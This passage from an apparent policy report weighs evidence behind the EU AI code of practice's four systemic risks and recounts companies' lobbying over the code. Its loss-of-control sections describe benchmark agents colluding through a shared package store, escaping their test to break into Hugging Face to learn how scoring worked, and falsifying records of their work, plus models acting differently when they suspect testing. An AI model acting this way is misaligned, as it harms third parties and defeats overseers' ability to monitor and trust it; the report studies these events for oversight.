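- External validity: the result also holds outside the test. Meta tested whether Llama 3 would comply with harmful requests, but did not allow for users removing the safeguards, which is cheap to do.
- Reproducibility: other people get the same result from the same data and methods.
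- Portability: different organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

The final code includes the first three. Paskov and colleagues wrote partly for the chairs of the working groups, but these are ordinary principles of experimental science and the code doesn't attribute them to anyone, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced the code. Paskov and colleagues also proposed a standing group of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date. Almost two years later, in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026), the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez were still asking for better ways to measure safety.

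External validity is the hardest of these to achieve for systemic risk. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of people who try, times the chance that each one succeeds, times the damage each success would do. An experiment can estimate how much a model changes the chance of success under conditions the researchers chose, but it provides almost no evidence about how many people would try or how much damage each success would do. Samwald and colleagues leave it to each provider to fill this gap by writing scenarios for every risk, modelling it and estimating it.

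### Biological and chemical weapons

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without help from a model. The two best-known early studies appeared in January 2024, and neither found a clear effect.

RAND had small teams play attackers planning a biological attack over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

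OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but with only about 25 people in each arm, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study also tested only written answers.

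By the spring of 2025 the evidence looked more worrying. The Virology Capabilities Test, published that April by Jasper Götting and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got 22.1% right on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 got 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the experts (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The experts' score is low partly because an answer counted only if it included every correct statement on a list and no wrong ones.

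Developers' own results also suggested that AI could help people acquire biological weapons. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic reported a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier trials of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic still applied stricter safeguards when it released the model, because it could no longer rule out that they were necessary.

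When the code came out, there was good evidence that models knew a lot of biology and some evidence that they helped people plan, but no large trial had yet shown that a model could help a beginner at the laboratory bench. This evidence was enough to list the risk as a precaution, but it would not have met Recital 111's standard of a strong predictor.

Two larger studies followed, both with the leading models of mid-2025, and at first sight they contradict each other.

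Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, all on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background took the written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people with technical training did longer programming tasks, either with AI throughout or without it. Access to AI made the novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

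The effect is large, but ten people is a small sample for the written tests, and participants knew which condition they were in. Some had experience evaluating language models, which probably made them better than average at using them. However, the models alone often outscored the novices who used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of the models.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that imitated separate steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the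 internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, but the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

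Partial progress is more informative. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fourfold gain like the one on the computer tests is therefore unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

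The two studies used the same generation of models, so the difference probably comes largely from the step between knowing what to do and doing it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

But in November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models give more accurate advice. Some of the apparent barrier of manual skill was therefore a weakness of the models, which developers have since reduced. Only a new trial with current models could show whether better advice leads more novices to finish.

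Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warned against treating their result as a worst case. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how what biosecurity tests measure differs from an estimate of real-world risk. There is much less public evidence on the other parts of the named risk. Developers have worked with government agencies on nuclear risks, but the results are mostly secret, and no one has published a chemical equivalent of the laboratory trial.

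### Harmful manipulation

Persuasion is easier to study than weapons because researchers can safely test a model's persuasiveness on people and measure the effect. Some of the best-designed experiments on the four risks are therefore about manipulation, although most companies had left it out of their safety frameworks.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment on persuasion in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, two months before the final code. They had 900 people in the United States debate a social or political question online against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher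 than with a human opponent (95% interval 26% to 161%). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the personal facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

In a study published in March 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether larger language models are more persuasive. They had 24 models of very different sizes write short messages on ten American political issues, and tested the messages on almost 26,000 people. The gains from size diminished sharply, and the most advanced models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of their advantage came from staying coherent and on topic.

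Hackenburg's group published a much larger study eleven days after the code came out. Hackenburg was by then working with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute). About 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Personal information about the listener added less than one point on average. This last finding casts some doubt on Salvi's result, which came from a far smaller sample and has a wide confidence interval.

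These findings matter for the EU's threshold because they show that compute increases one of the named risks, manipulation, only weakly. With the special training, a small open model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Such a model would be far below 10^25 FLOP, so its provider would have no duty to assess manipulation. Any case for including manipulation on the code's list has to rest on something other than compute, such as the number of people who talk to the most popular models.

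The trials also measure persuasion, which is slightly different from the risk the code describes. Samwald and colleagues list *harmful* manipulation, and a model that changes people's minds with accurate arguments is only persuading them. The large study partly links the two, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate.

Later trials, published in *Nature* in December 2025, came closer to real politics by having voters talk to a model that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by around ten points.

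Such effects are large for a single conversation, but participants had agreed to take part and stayed attentive to the end. In ordinary life, people can end the conversation, and they also hear opposing arguments. Some of the effect also fades, with roughly two fifths remaining after a month in Hackenburg's large study. Nobody has shown that AI persuasion changed the result of an election, and an experiment with paid volunteers could not show it.

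### Cyber offence

Researchers first tested AI hacking with human training exercises, in which contestants break into deliberately weak software to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Cybench, published in August 2024, collected 40 such tasks from professional competitions. The best AI agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours.

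Test results can depend heavily on the set-up. In an April 2024 experiment by Richard Fang and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 real, publicly known vulnerabilities when it had the official description of each flaw, and 7% without it. The agent could usually exploit a flaw that had been described to it but could rarely find one itself, though 15 cases are too few for precise percentages.

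AISI had been testing models since November 2023, but it published its first overall analysis, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, after the code was final. The report found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The evidence in July 2025 therefore supported a clear trend, from a low starting point, on tasks designed for practice.

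Progress then became faster than the trend. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", simulations of whole networks that an attacker must work through in stages. One imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. In 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AISI announcement reported in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

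Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. For the first range, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 83%. The exact rate matters less than it would for a product, because an attacker can try again. But a simulation reproduces the defenders' response poorly. Staff at a real company may notice the intrusion, and each failed attempt gives them another chance to do so.

The leap also poses a problem for the code, which requires signatories to estimate when their models will pass the next level of risk. The Decoder reported that the latest models had moved so far from earlier trends that forecasts were becoming less reliable.

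In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but the AI also overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords. The report is good evidence that attackers use these tools in real operations, although it comes from the company that sells the tool, and nobody knows how well the group would have done without it. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, and a test of attacking skill alone cannot show which side gains more.

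### Loss of control

Of the four risks, loss of control had the least direct evidence when the code came out. Researchers could hardly test whether people would lose control of a model, so they measured abilities that would make this more likely. In April 2025, AISI divided the process of a model copying itself to other computers into 86 tasks. No model could do the whole process, but the best one passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

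The most influential measurement is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Its researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded or estimated how long skilled people need for each. They then let models try the tasks alone and fitted a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

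Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of tasks that are a quarter as long as h, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that people can safely hand the model an hour of work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the best models of February 2026 would have reached a little under three hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. Even the lower end is twice the projection. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough for the model.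 METR also revised the task set between the two estimates, so they are not exactly comparable.

A long horizon shows that a model can act for longer without help, which most loss-of-control scenarios require, but not that it would want to escape supervision or would succeed if people tried to stop it. It also overstates practical usefulness, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result. In a trial METR published on the day the code came out, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their usual work when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

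Evidence about what models tend to do was weaker than evidence about what they can do. By July 2025, researchers had found that models sometimes behave deceptively, but mostly in scenarios built to provoke deception. Critics could reasonably object that such scenarios are a poor guide to real use. An incident at OpenAI a year later partly resolved that objection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

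In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym, in which agents attack software through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but hundreds of them worked together and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Stan called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

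The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with tasks that the benchmark's makers had unintentionally made impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the agents recognised this, which apparently motivated them to cheat.

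The agents noticed one another through a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. They worked out early how to produce the flags, but believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject any flag they had not earned. In fact, OpenAI had not switched on that check. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked, although early news reports, including Stan's, had described the attack as theft. In about 7% of the records that METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of what they appeared to have done.

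An observed incident cannot be dismissed as artificial in the way an experiment can, and in this one the target was a real company. The incident also showed that agents with a common problem may organise themselves and achieve more together than any of them could alone, which tests of single agents cannot reveal.

The incident is much less useful for estimating how often such behavior occurs. Dividing 700 by the number of agents launched would give a small percentage, but the agents persuaded one another, so they are not 700 separate cases. It might be more accurate to count them as one event that a few agents started. Ordinary users would also rarely create the same conditions. The agents' job was hacking, some tasks had no solution, and one of the models was an internal version that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

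The investigation has limits. Three researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text, and the investigators admitted that some of their choices were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stood by their conclusions, and OpenAI's willingness to share so many records makes the account more credible than a company's own report would be. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave her personal view on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was "a major warning shot".

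The incident is evidence for two of the named risks, cyber offence and loss of control. It shows that models can break into a real and presumably defended network without human direction. It also fits the code's final definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It does not show that the agents were impossible to stop, and the attack wound down on 12 July as many of the runs ended. The harm was not systemic in the Act's sense, because it did not spread through the EU market or endanger the public.

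The code (Samwald and colleagues) requires a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses involving its own or similar models suggest that its risks are not acceptable. An incident at one company can therefore require others to reassess their frameworks. Several signatories build models similar in ability to OpenAI's.

The break-in also resulted from testing, as did another incident that AISI reported in August 2026. Agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. Making a test more realistic in this way improves its external validity but also makes it more dangerous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet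 access and added live monitoring before resuming most of the work. Article 55 requires providers to test their models adversarially, so complying with it carries a risk of this kind of accident.

### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This problem has become serious since Paskov and colleagues proposed their four qualities, which do not directly cover it. AISI calls it an important limitation of its own work because it may make the results unreliable. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model behaves in the laboratory as it would elsewhere.

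AISI has tried to make the tests more convincing, for instance by simulating the everyday work of a coding agent inside an AI company. It found that models suspected a test much less often in that setting. Testers usually detect such suspicions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, so this method may become less reliable too.

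The problem affects the four risks unequally. The laboratory trial and the persuasion studies measured what people did, so a model could distort the result only by deliberately giving bad help. In a cyber test, a model could hold back and so look less dangerous than it is. Tests for loss of control are affected most, because they aim to show how a model behaves when it detects no oversight.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better, though. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and they attacked mainly because of how they believed OpenAI would score them.

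### The four risks compared

The evidence for all four risks has grown since July 2025, most of all for cyber offence and loss of control, where it now includes events outside the laboratory. The ratings below are a judgement of how well the public evidence shows that models have the relevant ability or tendency. The evidence does not establish how likely harm across society is for any of the four.

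| Named risk | Evidence in July 2025 | Evidence in December 2026 | What still separates it from harm across society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Moderate for biological knowledge and planning; weak for laboratory work; very little public evidence for the other fields | Strong for biological tasks on a computer; weak to moderate for laboratory work, with a gain of about 1.4 times; still very little for the other fields | Obtaining materials, completing the whole process, and the number of people who would try |
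| Cyber offence | Moderate: steady progress on practice tasks and known flaws | Strong: models complete simulated attacks on whole networks and have broken into real systems | How well defenders respond, and whether damage spreads beyond single targets |
| Loss of control | Weak: growing ability to work alone, and misbehaviour mostly in artificial scenarios | Moderate: hundreds of agents acted together against their operator's intentions | Whether people could fail to stop a model, and how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use |
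| Harmful manipulation | Moderate: randomised trials found real effects, with little gain from larger models | Strong for short-term changes of opinion; weak for lasting ones | Effects on behaviour and elections, where people choose what they read and hear opposing views |

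## Company objections to the evidence and what they changed

In July 2025 the public evidence on loss of control was weak, and no large trial had tested whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Companies could have objected to the code on those grounds, as Hugging Face had in late 2024, when it told the drafters that much of their risk list lacked a scientific basis. Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act, cost too much and exposed trade secrets.

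Companies could comment on which risks to list before the drafters had written a list. The AI Office's summer 2024 questionnaire, reproduced in a submission by the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024), had a heading for "risk taxonomy". Much of what providers said later is not public because they said it in closed workshops.

Germany's lobbying register fills part of the gap by publishing papers that companies send to ministries and members of parliament. Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) lists six papers from Google. The company sent the first on 23 October 2024, the day of the first provider workshop, and a 102-page paper on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*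 (2025) lists seven papers from Microsoft on the AI Act, up to October 2025. Because these papers went to German officials, they are good evidence of what the companies wanted but don't show what the chairs read.

### Hugging Face on the first draft

The code's first draft named six compulsory risks. Hugging Face disputed most of them in *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments published on 12 December. It said recent work had shown that CBRN risks remained remote, and that persuasion depended too much on context to evaluate in the model alone. It called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition" and thought automated AI research could at most make other risks worse. It found reasonably specific accounts of harm only for cyber offence and discrimination, and thought even those were hard to connect to measurable properties of a model.

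Hugging Face expected most large-scale harm to come from companies using immature AI in too many places. It gave the example of errors in AI-written code causing a worldwide outage like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024. It also cited the mass collection of personal data in chats and hackers using AI to search terabytes of material for leaked secrets.

Hugging Face also suggested that the list grew out of safety policies several large developers had already written, since a drafting process seeking agreement would naturally start with the topics they covered. It argued that this would hurt smaller developers, which cannot share solutions to a risk without agreed evidence about it, whereas a large company has the resources to comply by showing effort. Hugging Face wanted the drafters to collect evidence that does not depend on a particular model before defining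 the risks. Independent researchers would do much of the work, perhaps under the AI Office's scientific panel.

The theory fits CBRN harm and cyber offence, which most company frameworks covered. It fits manipulation badly, since nearly all those frameworks left it out, and it doesn't fit discrimination at all. Hugging Face read the evidence on CBRN harm fairly at the time, because the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024 had found no significant effect. But those trials were small, and more worrying results followed within months.

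Its own alternative had the same kind of gap. The CrowdStrike outage showed that one bad update can disrupt airlines and hospitals, but it wasn't evidence about AI-written code. The example of hackers has held up better, and so has loss of control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face's platform in July 2026 were acting against their operator's intentions.

Better data would not settle the underlying disagreement. Hugging Face wanted effort to go where the evidence of harm was strongest. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had proposed, as a drafting principle, that measures be stricter for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm". On that principle, a risk should not be dropped because the evidence is thin if the harm could be very severe. The final code's appeal to precaution rests on the same position.

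The second draft appeared a week after Hugging Face's post and changed several things the company had criticised. The chairs merged automated AI research into another risk, explained for the first time how they had chosen the list of risks, and named infrastructure failures among the optional ones. They did not attribute any of these changes to a particular respondent, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's criticism prompted them.

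In another document titled *EU AI Act*, the company commented on the third draft. It praised the new criteria for evidence, which included past incidents, and the clearer rules on when a risk is acceptable, but objected that the chairs had kept two of the categories it found most problematic.

### What the larger companies disputed

Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April 2025, makes nine recommendations about models with systemic risk. Four rest at least partly on a claim about what evaluation can do:

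- outside assessment should be optional, because the science of evaluation is young and there are few qualified assessors;
- the code should not prescribe qualifications for evaluators, because nobody has shown that a doctorate makes for better evaluations;
- manipulation should come off the compulsory list, because it is hard to measure in a model alone;
- companies should test only in the languages they claim to support, because good tests in other languages are scarce.

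Microsoft also warned that a report due early in a model's development would give a misleading picture of the finished product, an objection that arguably belongs with the four above. Its other four objections concern the interpretation of the law or the amount of work. Microsoft cited no study for any of the nine.

Google's objections engaged less with the evidence. In its two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, sent to the German finance ministry in February 2025, it complained of "scope creep", excessive disclosure and harm to Europe's economy. It called some safety requirements technically unsound without explaining why. Neither company disputed the 10^25 presumption in these papers. Google had criticised compute thresholds in 2023, but the code's drafters had no power to change them.

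Trade bodies raised similar objections. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, objected to the outside risk assessments in the third draft and later called the final code a disproportionate burden. Twelve European digital associations found the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and complained mainly about reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German appliedAI Institute disputed that the safety section was "newcomer friendly", saying smaller firms would still need a lot of money and staff to comply.

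The table sorts the main objections to the safety rules by what they dispute. The last column compares the final text with the draft that drew the objection.

| Objection | Who made it | What it mainly disputes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN harm and loss of control are too remote or too vague | Hugging Face | Research finding | Both kept |
| Manipulation cannot be assessed in a model alone | Hugging Face, Microsoft | Research finding, then the law | Kept, with a new definition |
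| Discrimination should be optional | Google, Microsoft | Reading of the law | Made optional in the third draft |
| Outside evaluation should be optional | Google, Microsoft, CCIA Europe | Reading of the law, then cost and the state of the science | Kept, with exceptions |
| Numerical targets reward the wrong things | Google, Microsoft | Use of a proxy | Dropped in the third draft |
| A doctorate is a poor test of an evaluator | Microsoft | Use of a proxy | Kept, with alternatives |
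| Six-monthly reports waste experts' time | Google, Microsoft | Cost | Narrowed |
| Near misses go beyond the Act | Microsoft | Reading of the law, then cost | Largely dropped |

Only two of the eight objections are mainly about research findings, and another cites the state of the science in support. The drafters kept all three disputed requirements in some form. Objections about proxies, cost and law had more success, though not always.

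The companies could still reasonably argue about law, because a code that helps providers comply with an act should stay close to that act. Scholars made some of the same points. In its response to the second draft, the Association for Computing Machinery's European policy committee (ACM Europe TPC) found that many measures depended on how other firms use a model in their own products, which the provider may not control. Microsoft made the same argument in both of its papers.

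### Discrimination and manipulation

The strongest sign of company influence is that the chairs moved discrimination from the compulsory to the optional risks between December 2024 and March 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had both asked for this, in identical wording, in confidential papers for EU governments.

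The two companies had therefore coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's draft. The timing also fits the idea that they influenced the change. But the chairs gave a different reason, that the risk was not specific to the most advanced models and other laws dealt with it better. Many people could have reached that conclusion from the text of the Act. The two companies got what they asked for, but the record does not show that they got it because they asked.

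Microsoft made nearly the same argument about manipulation in April, without success. It wrote that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, depends on how a product works and is already covered by the Act's ban on manipulative systems.

Microsoft did not use Kobi Hackenburg's study of March 2025, which was already public and had found the largest models barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. The study strongly supports the better of Microsoft's two claims, that the risk is not specific to advanced models, but it weakens the claim about measurement because it measured persuasion directly.

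### Outside evaluators

The first draft contained a measure on independent expert assessment of risks and safeguards. According to Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, sent in February 2025, the second draft expected companies to give outside evaluators enough time, engineering help, computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to the model on request. Microsoft replied that companies normally gave selected assessors access under strict confidentiality and security conditions. Google said compulsory outside assessment contradicted the Act, could expose its intellectual property and would create bottlenecks.

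The third draft still required providers to obtain an outside assessment before placing a model on the market. A legal commentary published on 8 April 2025 on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, supported the companies' objection that the Act does not provide for this. The objection is well founded in law, since Recital 114 allows internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. It is weaker against the code, because signing is voluntary. A provider that prefers to test entirely in-house may instead try to convince the AI Office that this is adequate.

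Microsoft's argument that the science is immature is harder to accept. Paskov and colleagues also described this problem in 2024, but a company's own testers use the same immature methods and have more reason to want a good result. A second opinion is worth more when nobody can yet say which tests are valid. The shortage of qualified assessors is a stronger objection, because a strict rule could delay a launch while the provider searches for one.

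Microsoft proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise itself, and it could find qualified assessors. The final text, by Samwald and colleagues, makes outside evaluation compulsory with two exceptions. One is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The other is for a provider that has searched early, for instance with a public call open for at least 20 working days, and found no suitable evaluator. That provider must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

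The exceptions resemble Microsoft's first and third conditions but omit the second, which would have excused every large developer with a good testing team. Companies must also give a number of independent evaluators free access after release. This includes access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe.

Other groups lobbied for a stricter rule. The Future of Life Institute stated in its 2025 entry in the German lobbying register that it wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. The final text is closer to the institute's position than to Microsoft's. The chairs published no measure-by-measure notes on their last round of changes, so it is impossible to tell whose comments mattered.

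### Reporting duties

Under the second draft, companies would assess every six months whether they were following their safety framework and whether it was still adequate. Google wrote that drafting such reports would keep "essential personnel away from core business". Microsoft wanted updates only after a major shift in a model's risks. Both companies also opposed the draft's performance indicators, which were numerical measures of whether a company was meeting a commitment. One was a fixed share of engineering hours, which Microsoft thought would discourage companies from automating their safety tests.

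The chairs removed the indicators from the third draft. In this case the companies' objection matches a reason on record, because the chairs had concluded that one of the targets, which concerned kinds of evidence, was easy to game. They had also promised in the first draft to avoid unnecessary proxy measures. Both sides seem to have been right, because hours spent are a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

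The third draft added a requirement that Microsoft disliked even more. Four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, a provider would have to submit forecasts of its capabilities and the risks it might pose, along with plans for dealing with those risks. Since companies notify early, most would have to write this before training had finished. Microsoft was right that such a document reveals little about the finished model, but it was partly meant to help the AI Office prepare, and an uncertain forecast can still do that.

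The final text does not require a separate early report on each model. A signatory must confirm its general safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release, and submit the full model report when it places the model on the market. It reviews the framework once a year. Signatories must still update the reports on their most capable models every six months, but they may skip an update if the model has not changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month.

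Microsoft also asked the chairs to remove the duty to document and report near misses, events that almost became serious incidents. The final code no longer requires companies to file separate reports on near misses. They must still mention related near misses when they report a serious incident, and a near miss can require them to reassess their framework.

Under the final deadlines, a company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. Article 55 itself requires companies to report serious incidents, and Microsoft accepted that duty.

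### The complaint about privileged access

Campaign groups thought the companies had far too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 American companies among those invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations took part mainly through large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the chairs would answer. Sources told the group that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, although the Commission had said it would share them. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

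Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they could put their case directly to the chairs, so they had less need for allies among the other participants. The chairs also had ordinary reasons to meet them, since only the developers know how they train and test their models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a compromise that included civil society although the Act did not require it.

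The groups also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had several of the large technology companies as paying members. According to the groups' sources, the consultants mostly organised meetings, but they also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A slanted summary could have influenced the drafters, though nobody has produced an example of one. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two organisations took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

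The complaints continued to the end of the process. Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati wrote on 30 June, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks. The US mission to the EU had also written to the Commission in April to oppose the code, Euronews (2025) reported.

Such access makes influence more likely, and the third draft did move towards the companies on several points. The final draft moved back on some of them, for example by restoring democracy to the definition of manipulation. The large companies also lobbied hard against compulsory outside evaluation but failed to remove it. The companies appear to have won mostly where they could offer the chairs a legal or practical reason that the chairs could defend in public.

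### The call for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter to the Commission. They asked it to delay the duties for general-purpose models due in August, and the later rules for high-risk AI systems, by two years. They argued that unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, but they did not dispute the evidence for any risk.

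The Commission refused the executives' request the next day, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time. The Digital Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules, which the executives had also wanted. The Commission justified that delay mainly by saying that technical standards were late, and the record does not show how much the letter contributed.

### Who signed and who refused

On the day the code appeared, Mistral announced that it would sign, a week after its chief executive had asked for a pause. A day after publication, Google and Meta were undecided and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI soon agreed to sign, and Anthropic followed later in July.

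Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Iyer (2025), in *Google says it will sign EU's AI code of practice*, quoted the company as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Months earlier, Meta's top lobbyist had said it would not sign without significant changes to the draft. Meta had also called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. It then got changes, but evidently not enough to persuade it to sign.

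Google signed the code on 30 July. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. He still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and exposed trade secrets, none of which relates to the evidence on systemic risk.

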